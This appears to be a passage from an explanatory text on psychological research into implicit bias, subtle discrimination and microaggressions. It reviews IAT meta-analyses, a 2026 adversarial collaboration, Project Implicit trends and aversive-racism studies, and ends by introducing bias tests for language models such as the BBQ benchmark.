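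Payne and two colleagues proposed in 2017 that test scores mostly reflect people's situations, a theory they call the "bias of crowds". Different surroundings bring different associations to mind, so Carter might score higher after a morning of reading advertisements for "young, energetic" staff than after lunch with a grandmother he admires. This would explain why individual scores change so much from one test to the next while the averages for counties or states stay much the same.

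Paul Connor and Ellen Evers objected in 2020 that averaging would produce the same pattern even if bias were a stable trait of individuals, because random errors cancel out. Suppose the true averages of two towns are 0.25 and 0.30, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.44. You can hardly tell from one resident's score which town they live in, but if you test 10,000 people in each town, the measured averages will almost certainly be in the right order. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg replied in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021) that they already accepted this, and that bias varies across both people and situations.

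The stability of regional averages therefore does not show how much residents and their surroundings each contribute. Testing people before and after they move would be more informative. In *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, Morehouse and Banaji (2024) treat the correlation between regional scores and important social outcomes as evidence that the race IAT is valid. However, regions also differ in wealth, history and many other ways, and a correlation across regions does not show that the residents with high scores are the ones who discriminate.

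### Implicit bias as an effect on behaviour

Gawronski and colleagues argue that much of this confusion comes from using "implicit bias" for two different things. They define implicit bias as occurring when cues about someone's group affect another person's behaviour without that person being aware of it. Bias on an implicit measure occurs when such cues affect performance in a test like the IAT. People taking the test often know that the faces they see are affecting their performance, so by this definition the IAT doesn't usually show implicit bias.

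Implicit bias and a biased test score can each occur without the other. Suppose Carter ends Ruth's interview early because of her age but sincerely thinks he ended it because he was tired. That is implicit bias even if his D is zero. Suppose instead that his D is 0.5 and he knows it, so he has somebody else conduct the interviews. He then has a biased test score, but he has not treated Ruth any differently.

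This definition makes implicit bias a kind of discrimination, as the earlier sections use the term, whereas the IAT is meant to measure a feeling or a belief. The definition also avoids a circular explanation. If a manager's "implicit bias" is the fact that she unknowingly favours younger applicants, it cannot also be the reason she favours them.

Gawronski and colleagues list 21 tests that psychologists call implicit and find no feature that sets them apart from other tests. "Unconscious" does not fit the IAT, and "indirect" and "hard to control" fit many tests that nobody calls implicit. Experiments have found that implicit tests also respond to how things are related, for example whether something starts an unpleasant noise or stops it. This counts against the view of some theorists that implicit tests detect bare associations while questionnaires detect beliefs about relations.

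Their definition is harder to apply than a seven-block test. A researcher could give each employer forty applications, half of them from older people, estimate how much age affected that employer's ratings, and then ask the employer whether age had any effect. An employer who was influenced by age but denies it might be unaware of the influence or might be lying. Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that awareness is difficult to measure. Still, such a study would at least examine the behaviour that people usually mean by implicit bias.

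### Three meta-analyses

The IAT could be useful even if it doesn't reveal anything unconscious, as long as it predicts discrimination that questionnaires miss. Three large meta-analyses have tested whether it does, with different results.

*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) combined 122 reports on subjects ranging from consumer brands to drug use. Overall, self-report correlated more strongly with behaviour and other outcomes than the IAT did, at 0.36 compared with 0.27. But in the 32 samples on how Black and white people treat each other, the IAT had the stronger correlation, at 0.24 compared with 0.12. This seemed to fit the test's purpose, since people have most reason to hide their attitudes on sensitive subjects.

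Oswald and colleagues re-examined the research on race and ethnicity in 2013. They estimated that the IAT on Black–white relations had a correlation of only 0.15 with the outcomes studied, and concluded that it predicted no better than simple questionnaires. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) attributed most of the difference between the two teams' estimates to which results each had included. Leaving out an outcome that nobody would expect the test to predict is reasonable, but researchers who make that choice after seeing the results can easily make a test look better than it is.

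Some of the early findings were also fragile. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* reports a reanalysis of two influential studies, from 2001 and 2005. Adding IAT scores barely reduced the errors in predicting people's behaviour, and the results changed when the researchers allowed for outliers or for disagreement between the people rating the behaviour.

Kurdi and colleagues had far more data. The plain correlation between the IAT and behaviour averaged about 0.10. The test's unique contribution was 0.14, compared with 0.11 for self-report. It is larger than the plain correlation because they corrected for measurement error. This correction is uncertain because only 20 per cent of the studies reported the reliability of their indirect measure, and only 33 per cent reported it for self-report. Kurdi and colleagues filled in the missing values with random draws from the likely range.

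| | Behaviour covered | IAT's average correlation | Compared with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | Between Black and white people | 0.24 | Better |
| Oswald and colleagues | Between Black and white people | 0.15 | No better |
| Kurdi and colleagues | Towards many kinds of social group | About 0.10 | Similar unique contribution |

The correlations vary widely between studies. Kurdi and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of true correlations would fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The average was 0.37 in the 13 samples with the best methods, judged on five criteria, and 0.02 in the 6 with the worst. One criterion was whether the researchers compared behaviour towards two groups, since the IAT also compares two groups. For example, a race IAT should predict the difference between someone's donations to a Black and a white student group better than it predicts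 either donation alone. Thirteen samples are not many, however, and a new study would have to meet all five criteria to show whether the 0.37 average can be replicated.

Kurdi and colleagues also found that the IAT predicted controlled behaviour about as well as automatic behaviour, such as how far away someone sits. Many psychologists had assumed that if the test detects automatic reactions, it should be best at predicting automatic behaviour. The finding counts against a simple theory in which automatic attitudes drive automatic behaviour and considered attitudes drive controlled behaviour.

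### The 2026 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together so that neither side can easily dismiss the result. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, March 2026) reports one on the IAT and competing measures. Its 13 authors included Eric Uhlmann, who worked on the 2009 meta-analysis, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who worked on the more sceptical one in 2013. The University of Pennsylvania's *Primary Adversarial Collaborations* lists the project as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers know the results.

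A new study was useful partly because the largest earlier comparison had not observed people's behavior. In *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, Axt, Buttrick and Feng tested more than 100,000 people on 250 outcomes, but they acknowledge relying on self-reports.

The 2026 study had 2,114 participants, all white Americans. They took four indirect tests of their attitudes to Black and white people:

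- the standard IAT
- a single-category IAT, with Black faces only
- the affect misattribution procedure
- an evaluative priming task, in which people judge words as good or bad just after seeing a face

Participants also answered questionnaires about their racial attitudes and completed four laboratory tasks that measured discrimination. In one, they decided whether to trust a partner with money. Trusting Black partners less than white ones would indicate discrimination.

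Any one of these measures is noisy, so Axt and colleagues used a structural equation model, which estimates what several measures of the same thing have in common and treats the rest as error. They estimated one factor for the indirect tests, one for the questionnaires, and one for discrimination, defined as whatever the four tasks shared. They then examined how the first two factors related to discrimination, and repeated the analysis in many reasonable ways to check that the result did not depend on a few analytic choices.

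The questionnaires explained about 45 per cent of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained a further 2.5 per cent or so. The second figure is the square of the model's standardised effect, which Schimmack gives as about 0.16 in Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*

The 45 per cent is a share of the variance in the discrimination factor, after the model has removed measurement error. The questionnaires may explain a much smaller share of the differences in how people acted in any one task, because the tasks were not very reliable. Suppose the discrimination factor accounts for 16 per cent of the differences in how much people trust Black and white partners. The questionnaires would explain 45 per cent of that 16 per cent, or about 7 per cent, and the indirect tests would add 0.4 per cent. Nobody could use either measure to predict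 with much confidence whom a particular person will trust.

A single test can predict little. *Willful Incompetence* reports plain correlations of 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11 between the standard IAT and the four tasks.

Axt and colleagues say that their results support both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. On the optimistic reading, the indirect tests predicted discrimination even after the researchers took the questionnaires into account, in a large study that sceptics helped to design. There was also some evidence that the tests predicted better among people with less mental self-control or less motivation to control their prejudice, as theories of automatic bias predict. On the pessimistic reading, the improvement in prediction was tiny and asking people directly worked far better, although the tests were invented mainly because people would not answer honestly.

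The pessimist has the better case if the aim is to predict how white Americans will behave in tasks like these. The study provides less evidence on whether automatic bias matters at work, where employers may have to justify their decisions and have more reason to hide what they think. The researchers all agreed that research should move to organisations that hold people accountable in this way.

### Schimmack's criticism

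Schimmack thinks that even the 2.5 per cent depends on a doubtful model. The factor for indirect tests was supposed to capture what four tests had in common, but it explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in the priming task and about 6 per cent in the affect misattribution procedure. It therefore mostly reflected what the other two tests, both IATs, shared, and they use almost the same procedure. People who are good at switching between sorting rules, for example, might get lower scores on both IATs, whatever they feel about race.

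He compares the two IATs to thermometers left in the sun, which agree with each other better than with a thermometer in the shade, but only because the sun has distorted both. If the IATs were better measures of racial bias, they should also have predicted discrimination better. But the affect misattribution procedure's correlations with the four tasks were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12, slightly higher on average than the standard IAT's.

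The published model allowed two of the questionnaires, but not the two IATs, to correlate for reasons other than racial attitudes. Under its assumptions, the indirect factor and the self-report factor correlated at only 0.41, which suggests that they measure different things. When Schimmack instead assumed that the IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid, the correlation rose to about 0.74. He also found that a model with a single racial attitude behind all 12 measures fitted the data very well once he allowed for similarities between a few of them.

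This is a strong objection to the claim that the IAT detects a separate, hidden attitude, but it does not prove that there is only one attitude. Equal validity is an assumption, and the margin of error around 0.74 runs from 0.56 to 0.92, which leaves room for two somewhat different attitudes.

*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* provides evidence on the other side. It describes studies of white Americans' support for a Black woman who sued a company for discriminating against her natural hairstyle. An IAT about hair and an IAT about race each predicted support, even after the researchers controlled for the other IAT and for self-report. If the two tests shared only their procedure, neither should have done so. Someone who believes in a single attitude could answer that questionnaires never measure it perfectly, so another imperfect test will often improve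 the prediction.

### Whether small effects add up

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek argue that even a correlation of 0.15 can matter a great deal, because a small effect can apply to many people at once or to the same person many times. Suppose a worker has to pass five reviews to reach a senior post, and managers pass 60 per cent of younger workers and 57 per cent of equally good older ones each time. About 778 of every 10,000 younger workers would pass all five, compared with 602 of every 10,000 older ones. The gap of three percentage points at each review makes older workers 23 per cent less likely to reach the senior post.

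The arithmetic is sound, but it only applies under certain conditions. Most of the managers must lean the same way, because if some favour older workers, gains at one review will offset losses at another. The gap must also go uncorrected, which it might not if the firm checked its promotion figures. And the bias that the test measures must cause the gap, which the correlation between IAT scores and conduct does not establish. The argument from accumulation is therefore a good reason to take small gaps in treatment seriously, but a weaker reason to think that the bias measured by the IAT explains them.

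### Trends since 2007

Project Implicit's website has collected IAT scores for long enough that researchers can track average bias over time. Individual scores are unstable, but random errors largely cancel out in a sample of thousands. Charlesworth and colleagues analysed 9.5 million American tests from 2007 to 2024, including 2.5 million from the last four years. Visitors also rate which group they prefer on a scale from −3 to 3. In the table, zero means no preference on either measure, and a positive number means a preference for straight, white, light-skinned, young, non-disabled, thin or cisgender people.

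| | IAT, 2007 | IAT, 2021 | IAT, 2024 | Self-report, 2007 | Self-report, 2021 | Self-report, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Race | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Skin tone | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Age | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Disability | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
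| Body weight | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Transgender people | – | 0.12 | 0.13 | – | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Between 2007 and 2020, self-reported bias fell on all six topics the website then covered. IAT scores fell by about 65 per cent for sexuality and by about a quarter for race, but hardly changed for age. From 2021 to 2024, bias rose on every topic and by both measures, although statistical forecasts based on the earlier years had predicted further falls or little change.

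Self-reported bias about skin tone rose by 108 per cent and about race by 79 per cent, but these percentages are large because both measures started close to zero. The change for skin tone was a rise of 0.05 on a seven-point scale. The change for race was from a very slight average preference for Black people to almost no preference, which many people would not call an increase in bias. In 2024, bias about race and sexuality was still well below its 2007 level.

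The rise was larger in some groups. Conservatives' self-reported preference for straight people rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals moved slightly further towards preferring gay people. On race, both groups changed by similar small amounts. Younger visitors, whose bias had been falling fastest before 2020, now showed larger increases than older ones on most topics.

These volunteers came to the website out of interest or because a school or employer sent them. About two-thirds were women, and their average age was 30. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the data to keep the mix of sex, race, age, education and politics the same from year to year, and they found the same trends among people taking their first test. This makes it less likely that a change in visitors explains the results, but weighting cannot make volunteers representative of the country. The data also cannot show why bias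 rose. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest political hostility and the pandemic, among other causes, and several of these happened at the same time.

A study of 1.4 million volunteers in 33 other countries found that self-reported bias also fell between 2009 and 2019. The fall ranged from 18 per cent for body weight to 43 per cent for sexuality, according to *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025). IAT scores were steady for age, race and body weight, but ended about 20 per cent higher for skin tone. People's considered opinions may have changed while their automatic reactions did not, or people may have become less willing to admit to a preference. The second explanation is less convincing for sexuality, where IAT scores fell by 36 per cent, because people have much less control over their reaction times than over their answers to a questionnaire.

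## Discrimination that is hard to recognise

Much unequal treatment is hard to recognise, even for the person experiencing it. Self-reported prejudice in the Project Implicit data has fallen since 2007, but this does not show that employers now treat people more equally.

Someone's attitude can be blatant when their conduct is not, and vice versa. Carter may tell his friends that he can't stand older people, then reject Ruth with a charming letter about the high standard of applicants. His attitude is blatant, but nothing in the letter reveals it. Or he may be fond of Ruth, think of older people as sweet and in need of looking after, and tell her that he won't give a demanding job to a woman of 61. He would be astonished if anyone called him prejudiced, but Ruth knows why he turned her down.

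### Refusing a job and being cold

*Formal and Interpersonal Discrimination* (Hebl, Foster and colleagues, 2002) defines formal discrimination as discrimination in hiring, promotion, access and resources. Interpersonal discrimination occurs in how people behave when they meet, such as how long they talk, how friendly they sound and whether they make eye contact. Laws and company policies often forbid formal discrimination, but no law governs how much an employer smiles.

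To study both, the researchers sent 16 students to apply for jobs at shops in a Texas city. Each student wore a cap that said either "Gay and Proud" or "Texan and Proud", but did not know which, so the caption could not affect their behaviour. Each asked the same four questions: whether there were any jobs, whether they could fill in an application, what the work involved and whether they could use the bathroom. A hidden recorder taped the conversation. The table shows the results of 84 visits, though some recordings failed.

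| | "Gay and Proud" | "Texan and Proud" |
|---|---|---|
| Heard that a job was available | 43% | 56% |
| Could fill in an application | 60% | 71% |
| Got a callback | 12% | 19% |
| Could use the bathroom | 51% | 56% |
| Average length of conversation | 4 min 5 s | 6 min 23 s |
| Average number of words | 169 | 257 |
| Negativity, as the applicant rated it (1–9) | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Negativity, as listeners rated the tape (1–9) | 4.4 | 4.0 |

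None of the four formal differences was statistically significant, and Hebl and colleagues concluded that employers had mostly limited their bias to the way they talked. The shorter conversations are good evidence of interpersonal discrimination, but the listeners' ratings are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Although the paper reports the difference in ratings as significant, a gap of 0.4 is small compared with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the paper also lists a non-significant correlation of −0.14 between the cap and the same ratings.

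The study is also poor evidence that formal discrimination was absent. All four formal measures favoured the "Texan" cap. The callback rate was 37 per cent lower with the "Gay" cap, slightly more than the 33 per cent difference between Black and white names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. The researchers would have needed about 400 visits with each cap to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size. *Sexual Orientation Discrimination in the United Kingdom's Labour Market* (2014), a field experiment covering 5,549 firms, found that applicants who mentioned belonging to a gay and lesbian student union were less likely to get an interview.

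Some shop staff may also have disliked the political statement on the cap more than the applicant's sexuality. Hebl and colleagues acknowledge this, but could not think of a good comparison. They rejected "Straight and Proud" because it would have suggested the Ku Klux Klan.

The more negative an employer seemed, the less interested the applicants thought the employer was in hiring them, with a correlation of −0.50. Perceived negativity was more weakly correlated with actual callbacks, at −0.23. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the applicants gave both ratings on the same questionnaire, while callbacks were rare and depended on someone else.

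Treating someone warmly does not prove a lack of bias either. Barron, Hebl and King sent Black, Hispanic and Irish people to apply for jobs in shops, with or without a visible sign that they identified with their ethnic group. Staff were more positive and talked for longer when an applicant of a different race from their own displayed the sign. The sign may have reminded them not to seem prejudiced.

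### Aversive racism

Hebl and colleagues relied partly on the theory of aversive racism when they expected employers to avoid formal discrimination. Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the theory to explain how white Americans who sincerely believe in racial equality can still discriminate.

In the theory, such a person has picked up negative feelings about Black people from the surrounding culture. Dovidio, Pearson and colleagues (2008) call these feelings unconscious. They make him uneasy around Black people rather than hostile. He also wants to think of himself as fair, so when the right thing to do is obvious, he behaves well, because treating a Black person worse would look like racism even to him. When there is another possible reason for treating the person worse, his unease can lead him to do it, and he sincerely believes he acted for the other reason.

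The idea grew out of a study Gaertner published in 1973. Callers who sounded Black or white rang members of the Liberal and Conservative parties in Brooklyn, pretending to have dialled a wrong number. They said their car had broken down and they had no more change, and asked the person to ring a garage for them. Conservatives helped 92 per cent of the white callers and 65 per cent of the Black ones, while Liberals helped 85 and 75 per cent. But Liberals hung up early on 19 per cent of the Black callers and only 3 per cent of the white ones. A person who hangs up early can more easily think of it as ending a wrong-number call than as refusing to help someone.

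In 1977, Gaertner and Dovidio had white students overhear what sounded like chairs falling on another student. Among those who thought they were the only witness, 15 of 16 helped a Black victim and 13 of 16 helped a white one. Among those who thought others had heard it too, 6 of 16 helped a Black victim and 12 of 16 helped a white one. Students who believed there were other witnesses could tell themselves that someone else would help.

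In the best-known test, published in 2000, Dovidio and Gaertner asked white students to assess a candidate for a campus job as a peer counsellor. The candidate was Black or white and had strong, ambiguous or weak qualifications. The students recommended nearly all the strong candidates and very few of the weak ones, with no reliable difference by race. When the qualifications were ambiguous, they recommended 76 per cent of the white candidates and 45 per cent of the Black ones. The researchers ran the study in 1988–89 and again ten years later at the same college. The later students reported less prejudice, but their recommendations followed the same pattern.

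A gap that appears only among middling candidates could have a simpler explanation, which is that students mark every Black candidate down by the same small amount. Suppose the deduction is two points and students recommend anyone they rate above 60. A strong candidate who falls from 80 to 78 is still recommended, and a weak one who falls from 40 to 38 would have been rejected anyway. Only candidates just above the line, at 61 or 62, lose the recommendation. If this fully explained the gap, a scale of how strongly students recommend each candidate should show the same deduction at every level. Hebl and colleagues note that experiments of this kind usually find similar patterns on such scales and in yes-or-no decisions, which favours Dovidio and Gaertner's explanation.

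Gordon Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner showed in 2002 how people can find an excuse to discriminate. Students judged applicants to their university, some of whom had either strong grades or strong test scores, but not both. Students who had scored relatively high on a prejudice questionnaire gave extra weight to whichever of the two the Black applicant was weaker in. The study is therefore better evidence of how people justify discrimination than of discrimination by people who sincerely believe in equality.

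### How well the theory has held up

Saucier, Miller and Doucet (2005), in *Differences in Helping Whites and Blacks*, combined 48 tests of whether people help Black and white strangers equally. Overall, the 14,368 participants gave both groups about the same amount of help (*d* = 0.03 in favour of Black people). But the results varied a great deal between situations, so the researchers asked judges to rate each situation for features that might excuse a refusal.

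As the theory predicts, Black people received less help than white people when helping took more time or effort, when it was riskier or more difficult, or when the person in need was further away. However, financial cost and uncertainty about whether the person needed help made no difference. The judges also rated how justifiable it would be to refuse help, the closest measure of the theory's central idea, but these ratings did not predict discrimination.

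The theory predicts less discrimination in emergencies, because refusing help is hardest to excuse when someone is in danger, but Saucier and colleagues found more. In an exploratory analysis, discrimination was greatest where helping was easy and refusing would have serious consequences, with a *d* of 0.25 in favour of white people. Black and white people received equal help where helping was hard and refusing did little harm.

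Saucier and colleagues suggest that an emergency leaves people too stressed to control their first reaction. This may be right, but if people discriminate both when they have an excuse and when they have no time to look for one, the theory needs a way to predict which situations will produce fair treatment. The evidence is also old, with studies dating from 1967 to 1986, and not fully independent, since 13 of the 48 tests come from papers that Gaertner or Dovidio wrote or co-wrote.

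Other results are mixed too. *Aversive Discrimination in the Employment Interview*, a master's thesis (Grebinoski, 2002), found that participants rated a gay candidate lower than a straight one although they reported less prejudiced attitudes. Company policy and having to explain their ratings should have made discrimination harder to excuse, but neither changed the ratings. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's audit, better résumés widened the racial gap in callbacks, although under the theory strong qualifications should protect Black applicants. The theory's defenders can answer that employers ignored most of the résumés and didn't need an excuse for not replying.

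Even where the predicted pattern appears, it does not show that the people who discriminate sincerely believe in equality. People who know that they dislike Black people and want to hide it would also wait for a good excuse to discriminate. Crandall and Eshleman's justification–suppression model predicts much the same pattern without assuming that the dislike is unconscious.

### How a cool interview lowers performance

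A person's words and manner can also show different degrees of bias. In an experiment by Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002), white participants talked with a Black partner and a white one. Their self-reported racial attitudes predicted bias in what they said, while a reaction-time test predicted how friendly their nonverbal behaviour was. Two people could therefore leave the same conversation with different impressions if the speaker remembers his polite words and his partner noticed that he kept looking away. However, the later meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues does not support such a neat division between controlled behaviour, such as choosing words, and automatic behaviour, such as looking away.

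Carl Word, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper tested how an interviewer's cool manner affects a job applicant in *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (1974). In their first experiment, white students interviewed Black and white applicants who had been trained to behave alike. The interviewers sat further away from the Black applicants, made about 50% more speech errors with them, and ended their interviews about 25% sooner than those with white applicants.

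In the second experiment, the researchers trained white interviewers to copy one of these two styles. All the applicants this time were white, according to *Word, Zanna, & Cooper*, a University of Oregon course summary. Judges who watched thought the applicants who got the cool style performed worse and seemed more nervous. These applicants also sat further from the interviewer, made more speech errors, and found the interviewer less friendly.

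Word and his colleagues used only white applicants in the second experiment, which ruled out a difference in ability between the two groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a cool interviewer can make an applicant look worse. It does not show how large the effect is on Black applicants in real interviews, because they may have learned to cope with such treatment or may find it more upsetting. Both experiments were small, with about 15 interviewers in the first and about 30 applicants in the second. The researchers also did not measure the interviewers' attitudes, so the first experiment shows unequal treatment but not whether dislike, nervousness or a stereotype caused it.

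Even a warm interviewer can make an applicant perform worse. *When interviewers desire to confirm negative expectations* describes simulated interviews in which the researchers gave interviewers a low opinion of some applicants in advance. Interviewers who wanted to confirm that opinion asked these applicants few questions, which made the applicants perform relatively poorly. These interviewers were also especially warm, and the applicants came away with an inflated view of how they had done. Interviewers who wanted to be accurate questioned the applicants more thoroughly, which reduced the harm.

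If Carter interviews Ruth in either way, she will interview badly, and he will have a genuine reason to reject her. Someone who later compares the applicants' interview scores with his decisions will find nothing wrong.

### One defensible decision and forty

Suppose Carter is choosing between Ruth, who has more tax experience, and a 35-year-old with a better score on the software test. He picks the 35-year-old because of the test. A fair manager might have done the same, so this evidence alone doesn't show that the decision was biased. *With malice toward none* (2014) describes a similar case, in which a manager gives the benefit of the doubt to an employee whom the manager's daughter knows. Another employee, Robert, has no such connection and gets a smaller raise and no promotion, though the manager has nothing against him.

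Now suppose Carter makes 40 choices like this over several years, each between an older and a younger applicant who are equally good overall.

| | Chose the younger applicant | Chose the older applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Younger one has the better test score, older one more experience | 15 | 5 |
| Younger one has more experience, older one the better test score | 15 | 5 |

If age made no difference and each choice were a coin toss, the younger applicant would win at least 30 times out of 40 in only about one of every 900 such sets. A preference for test scores cannot explain the pattern, because it would have helped the older applicants in the second row. Like the students in Hodson's experiment, Carter seems to favour whichever qualification the younger applicant has.

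Ruth still cannot prove that Carter discriminated against her. A fair manager would have chosen about 20 older applicants and Carter chose 10, so about 10 of the 30 rejected older applicants were probably turned down because of their age. Judging by this pattern alone, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that Ruth was one of them.

The argument also depends on the applicants being equally good. If Carter's interview scores are part of the evidence, and he is cold towards older applicants in interviews, the records will make those applicants look worse than they are and hide some of the bias. A very large company must allow for chance too, because if it checked 900 fair managers, it should expect about one to have a record like Carter's.

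### Microaggressions

The psychiatrist Chester Pierce introduced the term "microaggression" in 1970, but most research on it followed a 2007 paper by the psychologist Derald Wing Sue and colleagues. They defined a microaggression as a short, ordinary interaction that conveys something demeaning to a person of colour because of their race. *The Immediate Effect of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer, Dorn and Mata, 2024) describes Sue's three types of microaggression and the dispute that followed.

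A microassault is an explicit attack, such as calling someone a racist name or pointedly avoiding them. A microinsult is a rude or insensitive comment, such as telling a Black colleague that he is surprisingly articulate. A microinvalidation dismisses what someone thinks, feels or has experienced, as when a white friend tells a Black woman that she is imagining a waiter's rudeness. Sue and colleagues thought that only microassaults were intentionally harmful. Some later researchers leave microassaults out because they are not subtle.

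The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld argued in 2017 that the evidence on microaggressions was too weak to justify the training programmes that organisations were basing on the idea. Monnica Williams, another psychologist, published a reply in 2020.

Lilienfeld's most basic complaint was that the concept of microaggressions was unclear, and he asked for an explicit list of the words and actions it covers. Sue's examples include saying that the most qualified person should get the job, which could be a dig at a Black colleague or a sincere view about hiring. Williams answered that nobody can judge such a remark without knowing its social context, and that researchers largely agree on the definition. In several studies, people who were more likely to commit microaggressions also scored higher on measures of racial prejudice. This is evidence that the remarks are related to prejudice on average,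 but it doesn't show whether a particular speaker was expressing prejudice, which a manager handling a complaint would have to decide.

He also questioned whether people who make these remarks have aggressive motives. Williams defines microaggressions as "deniable acts of racism that reinforce pathological stereotypes and inequitable social norms", and does not require the speaker to intend harm. This definition avoids having to prove a hidden motive, but calling a remark a microaggression then reveals little about what the speaker feels. Many listeners will still take the word "aggression" to imply hostility.

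Lilienfeld asked for evidence that microaggression questionnaires were reliable and for studies that did not depend entirely on what the targets reported. Emmer and colleagues consider the first request largely met. In a 2019 meta-analysis by Priscilla Lui and Lucia Quezada, 19 of 21 questionnaires had good or excellent internal consistency, meaning that people answered similar questions in similar ways. This does not show that the answers are accurate, because someone who takes offence easily would also answer consistently. Williams defended self-report by noting that psychologists rely on it for many accepted concepts. This is a good defence for a private feeling such as sadness, but a microaggression also involves something another person did.

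Lilienfeld suspected that people who often feel anxious or upset might notice more slights, or attract more of them. Emmer and colleagues cite Anthony Ong and others (2013), who followed people over time and found that microaggressions predicted worse mental health even after controlling for neuroticism, a general tendency towards negative emotions. This weakens Lilienfeld's explanation but does not rule it out, since statistical controls are imperfect. Emmer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt worse after recalling a microaggression than after recalling a neutral event. A better comparison would be an unpleasant event unrelated to race, such as getting a parking fine, because recalling that might have had the same effect.

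Finally, he asked for evidence that microaggressions cause poor mental health. Lui and Quezada found a correlation of about 0.20 between microaggressions and problems such as stress and depression, but only 1 of their 72 samples came from an experiment. Emmer and colleagues combined 73 experiments on discrimination of all kinds and found that it immediately worsened people's mental health by about 0.30 standard deviations. These experiments are much better evidence of cause, but they concern immediate reactions, especially anger, among mostly young and well-educated women. They do not show that brief, ambiguous remarks cause lasting illness.

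### Whether subtle discrimination does as much harm

*Not So Subtle* (Jones, Peddie and colleagues, 2016) analysed 90 effect sizes and found that subtle and overt discrimination were about equally strongly related to various bad outcomes for employees. It concluded that employers should take subtle discrimination at least as seriously as overt discrimination. The results are a good reason not to dismiss subtle discrimination, but similar correlations do not mean that a cold greeting hurts as much as a racist insult, because subtle slights might each do less harm but happen far more often.

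One theory is that subtle discrimination is especially harmful because its targets blame themselves, whereas targets of open discrimination can blame the other person's prejudice. The evidence for this is inconclusive. Emmer and colleagues note that a 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that attributing a single bad event to discrimination, rather than to oneself, protects mental health.

Correlations with perceived treatment also leave the cause uncertain. Depressed people may notice more slights, or a manager who is rude to everybody may make the whole office both unhappy and suspicious. *Workplace discrimination* (2018), another meta-analysis, found that the relationships between discrimination and health weakened substantially after the researchers controlled for negative affectivity, which is much the same as neuroticism.

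For example, suppose reported discrimination and depression correlate at 0.30, and each correlates at 0.45 with negative affectivity. The correlation that remains after controlling for it is:

(0.30 − 0.45 × 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45²) = about 0.12

This could mean that more than half of the original correlation came from some people's general gloom. But the same numbers would also fit if years of discrimination had made people gloomier, in which case the calculation removed part of the harm that discrimination did.

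Surveys that ask people how they have been treated also miss discrimination that those people did not notice. If Geoff Small had gone to see the Bristol flat on his own, he would not have noticed any discrimination to report.

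## Testing AI systems for stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination

A researcher can give an AI system the same job application thousands of times, changing only the applicant's age. A human employer would not review that many copies. Unequal treatment that nobody would notice in a single case is therefore easier to find in an AI system than in Carter, as long as the researcher knows which part of bias to look for.

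Most of these tests concern language models, the systems behind chatbots, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

| Kind of test | What the researcher compares | Nearest part of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How probable the model makes "are slow with software" after "older workers" and after "younger workers" | Stereotype |
| Question answering | Whom the model picks when a story doesn't say who did something | Stereotype |
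| Tone | How warm, hostile or demeaning the model's text is about different groups | Prejudice |
| Decision | Whether the model approves, rates or ranks people differently when only their group changes | Discrimination |

Researchers also sort bias by the harm it does. Representational harm, a term that *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes from Kate Crawford, occurs when a system reinforces the subordination of a group. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds something people want, such as a job or a loan. The first three kinds of test mostly concern representational harm, and decision tests mostly concern allocational harm. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models summarise résumés and found meaningful differences more often when they changed the applicant's race than when they changed the gender. Differences in summaries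 can also lead to allocational harm, because a manager who reads a thin summary of an applicant's career may not interview that person.

### Questions that leave room for a stereotype

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) is a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about short stories. A question in this style might begin: "Two bookkeepers, aged 61 and 35, started using the new payroll software on Monday." The model then has to say who struggled with the software, choosing between the 61-year-old, the 35-year-old and "not known". The story doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "not known". A longer version adds: "The 61-year-old finished the payroll by noon, while the 35-year-old rang the help desk four times."

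| | Who struggled with the software? | Who learned it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous story | Not known | Not known |
| Informative story | The 35-year-old | The 61-year-old |

Each cell helps rule out a different mistake in interpreting the answers. A model might name the 61-year-old in answer to any question, perhaps because the story mentions that person first. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which describes a Filipino version of the test, explains that the opposite question separates such habits from a stereotype. A model might also answer "not known" to every question about age. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) points out that such a model would look unbiased on the ambiguous stories. It would fail the informative ones, however. BBQ also swaps the two people's roles and the order in which the story mentions them.

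For ambiguous stories, the bias score works out as:

bias score = (answers that fit the stereotype − answers that go against it) ÷ all answers

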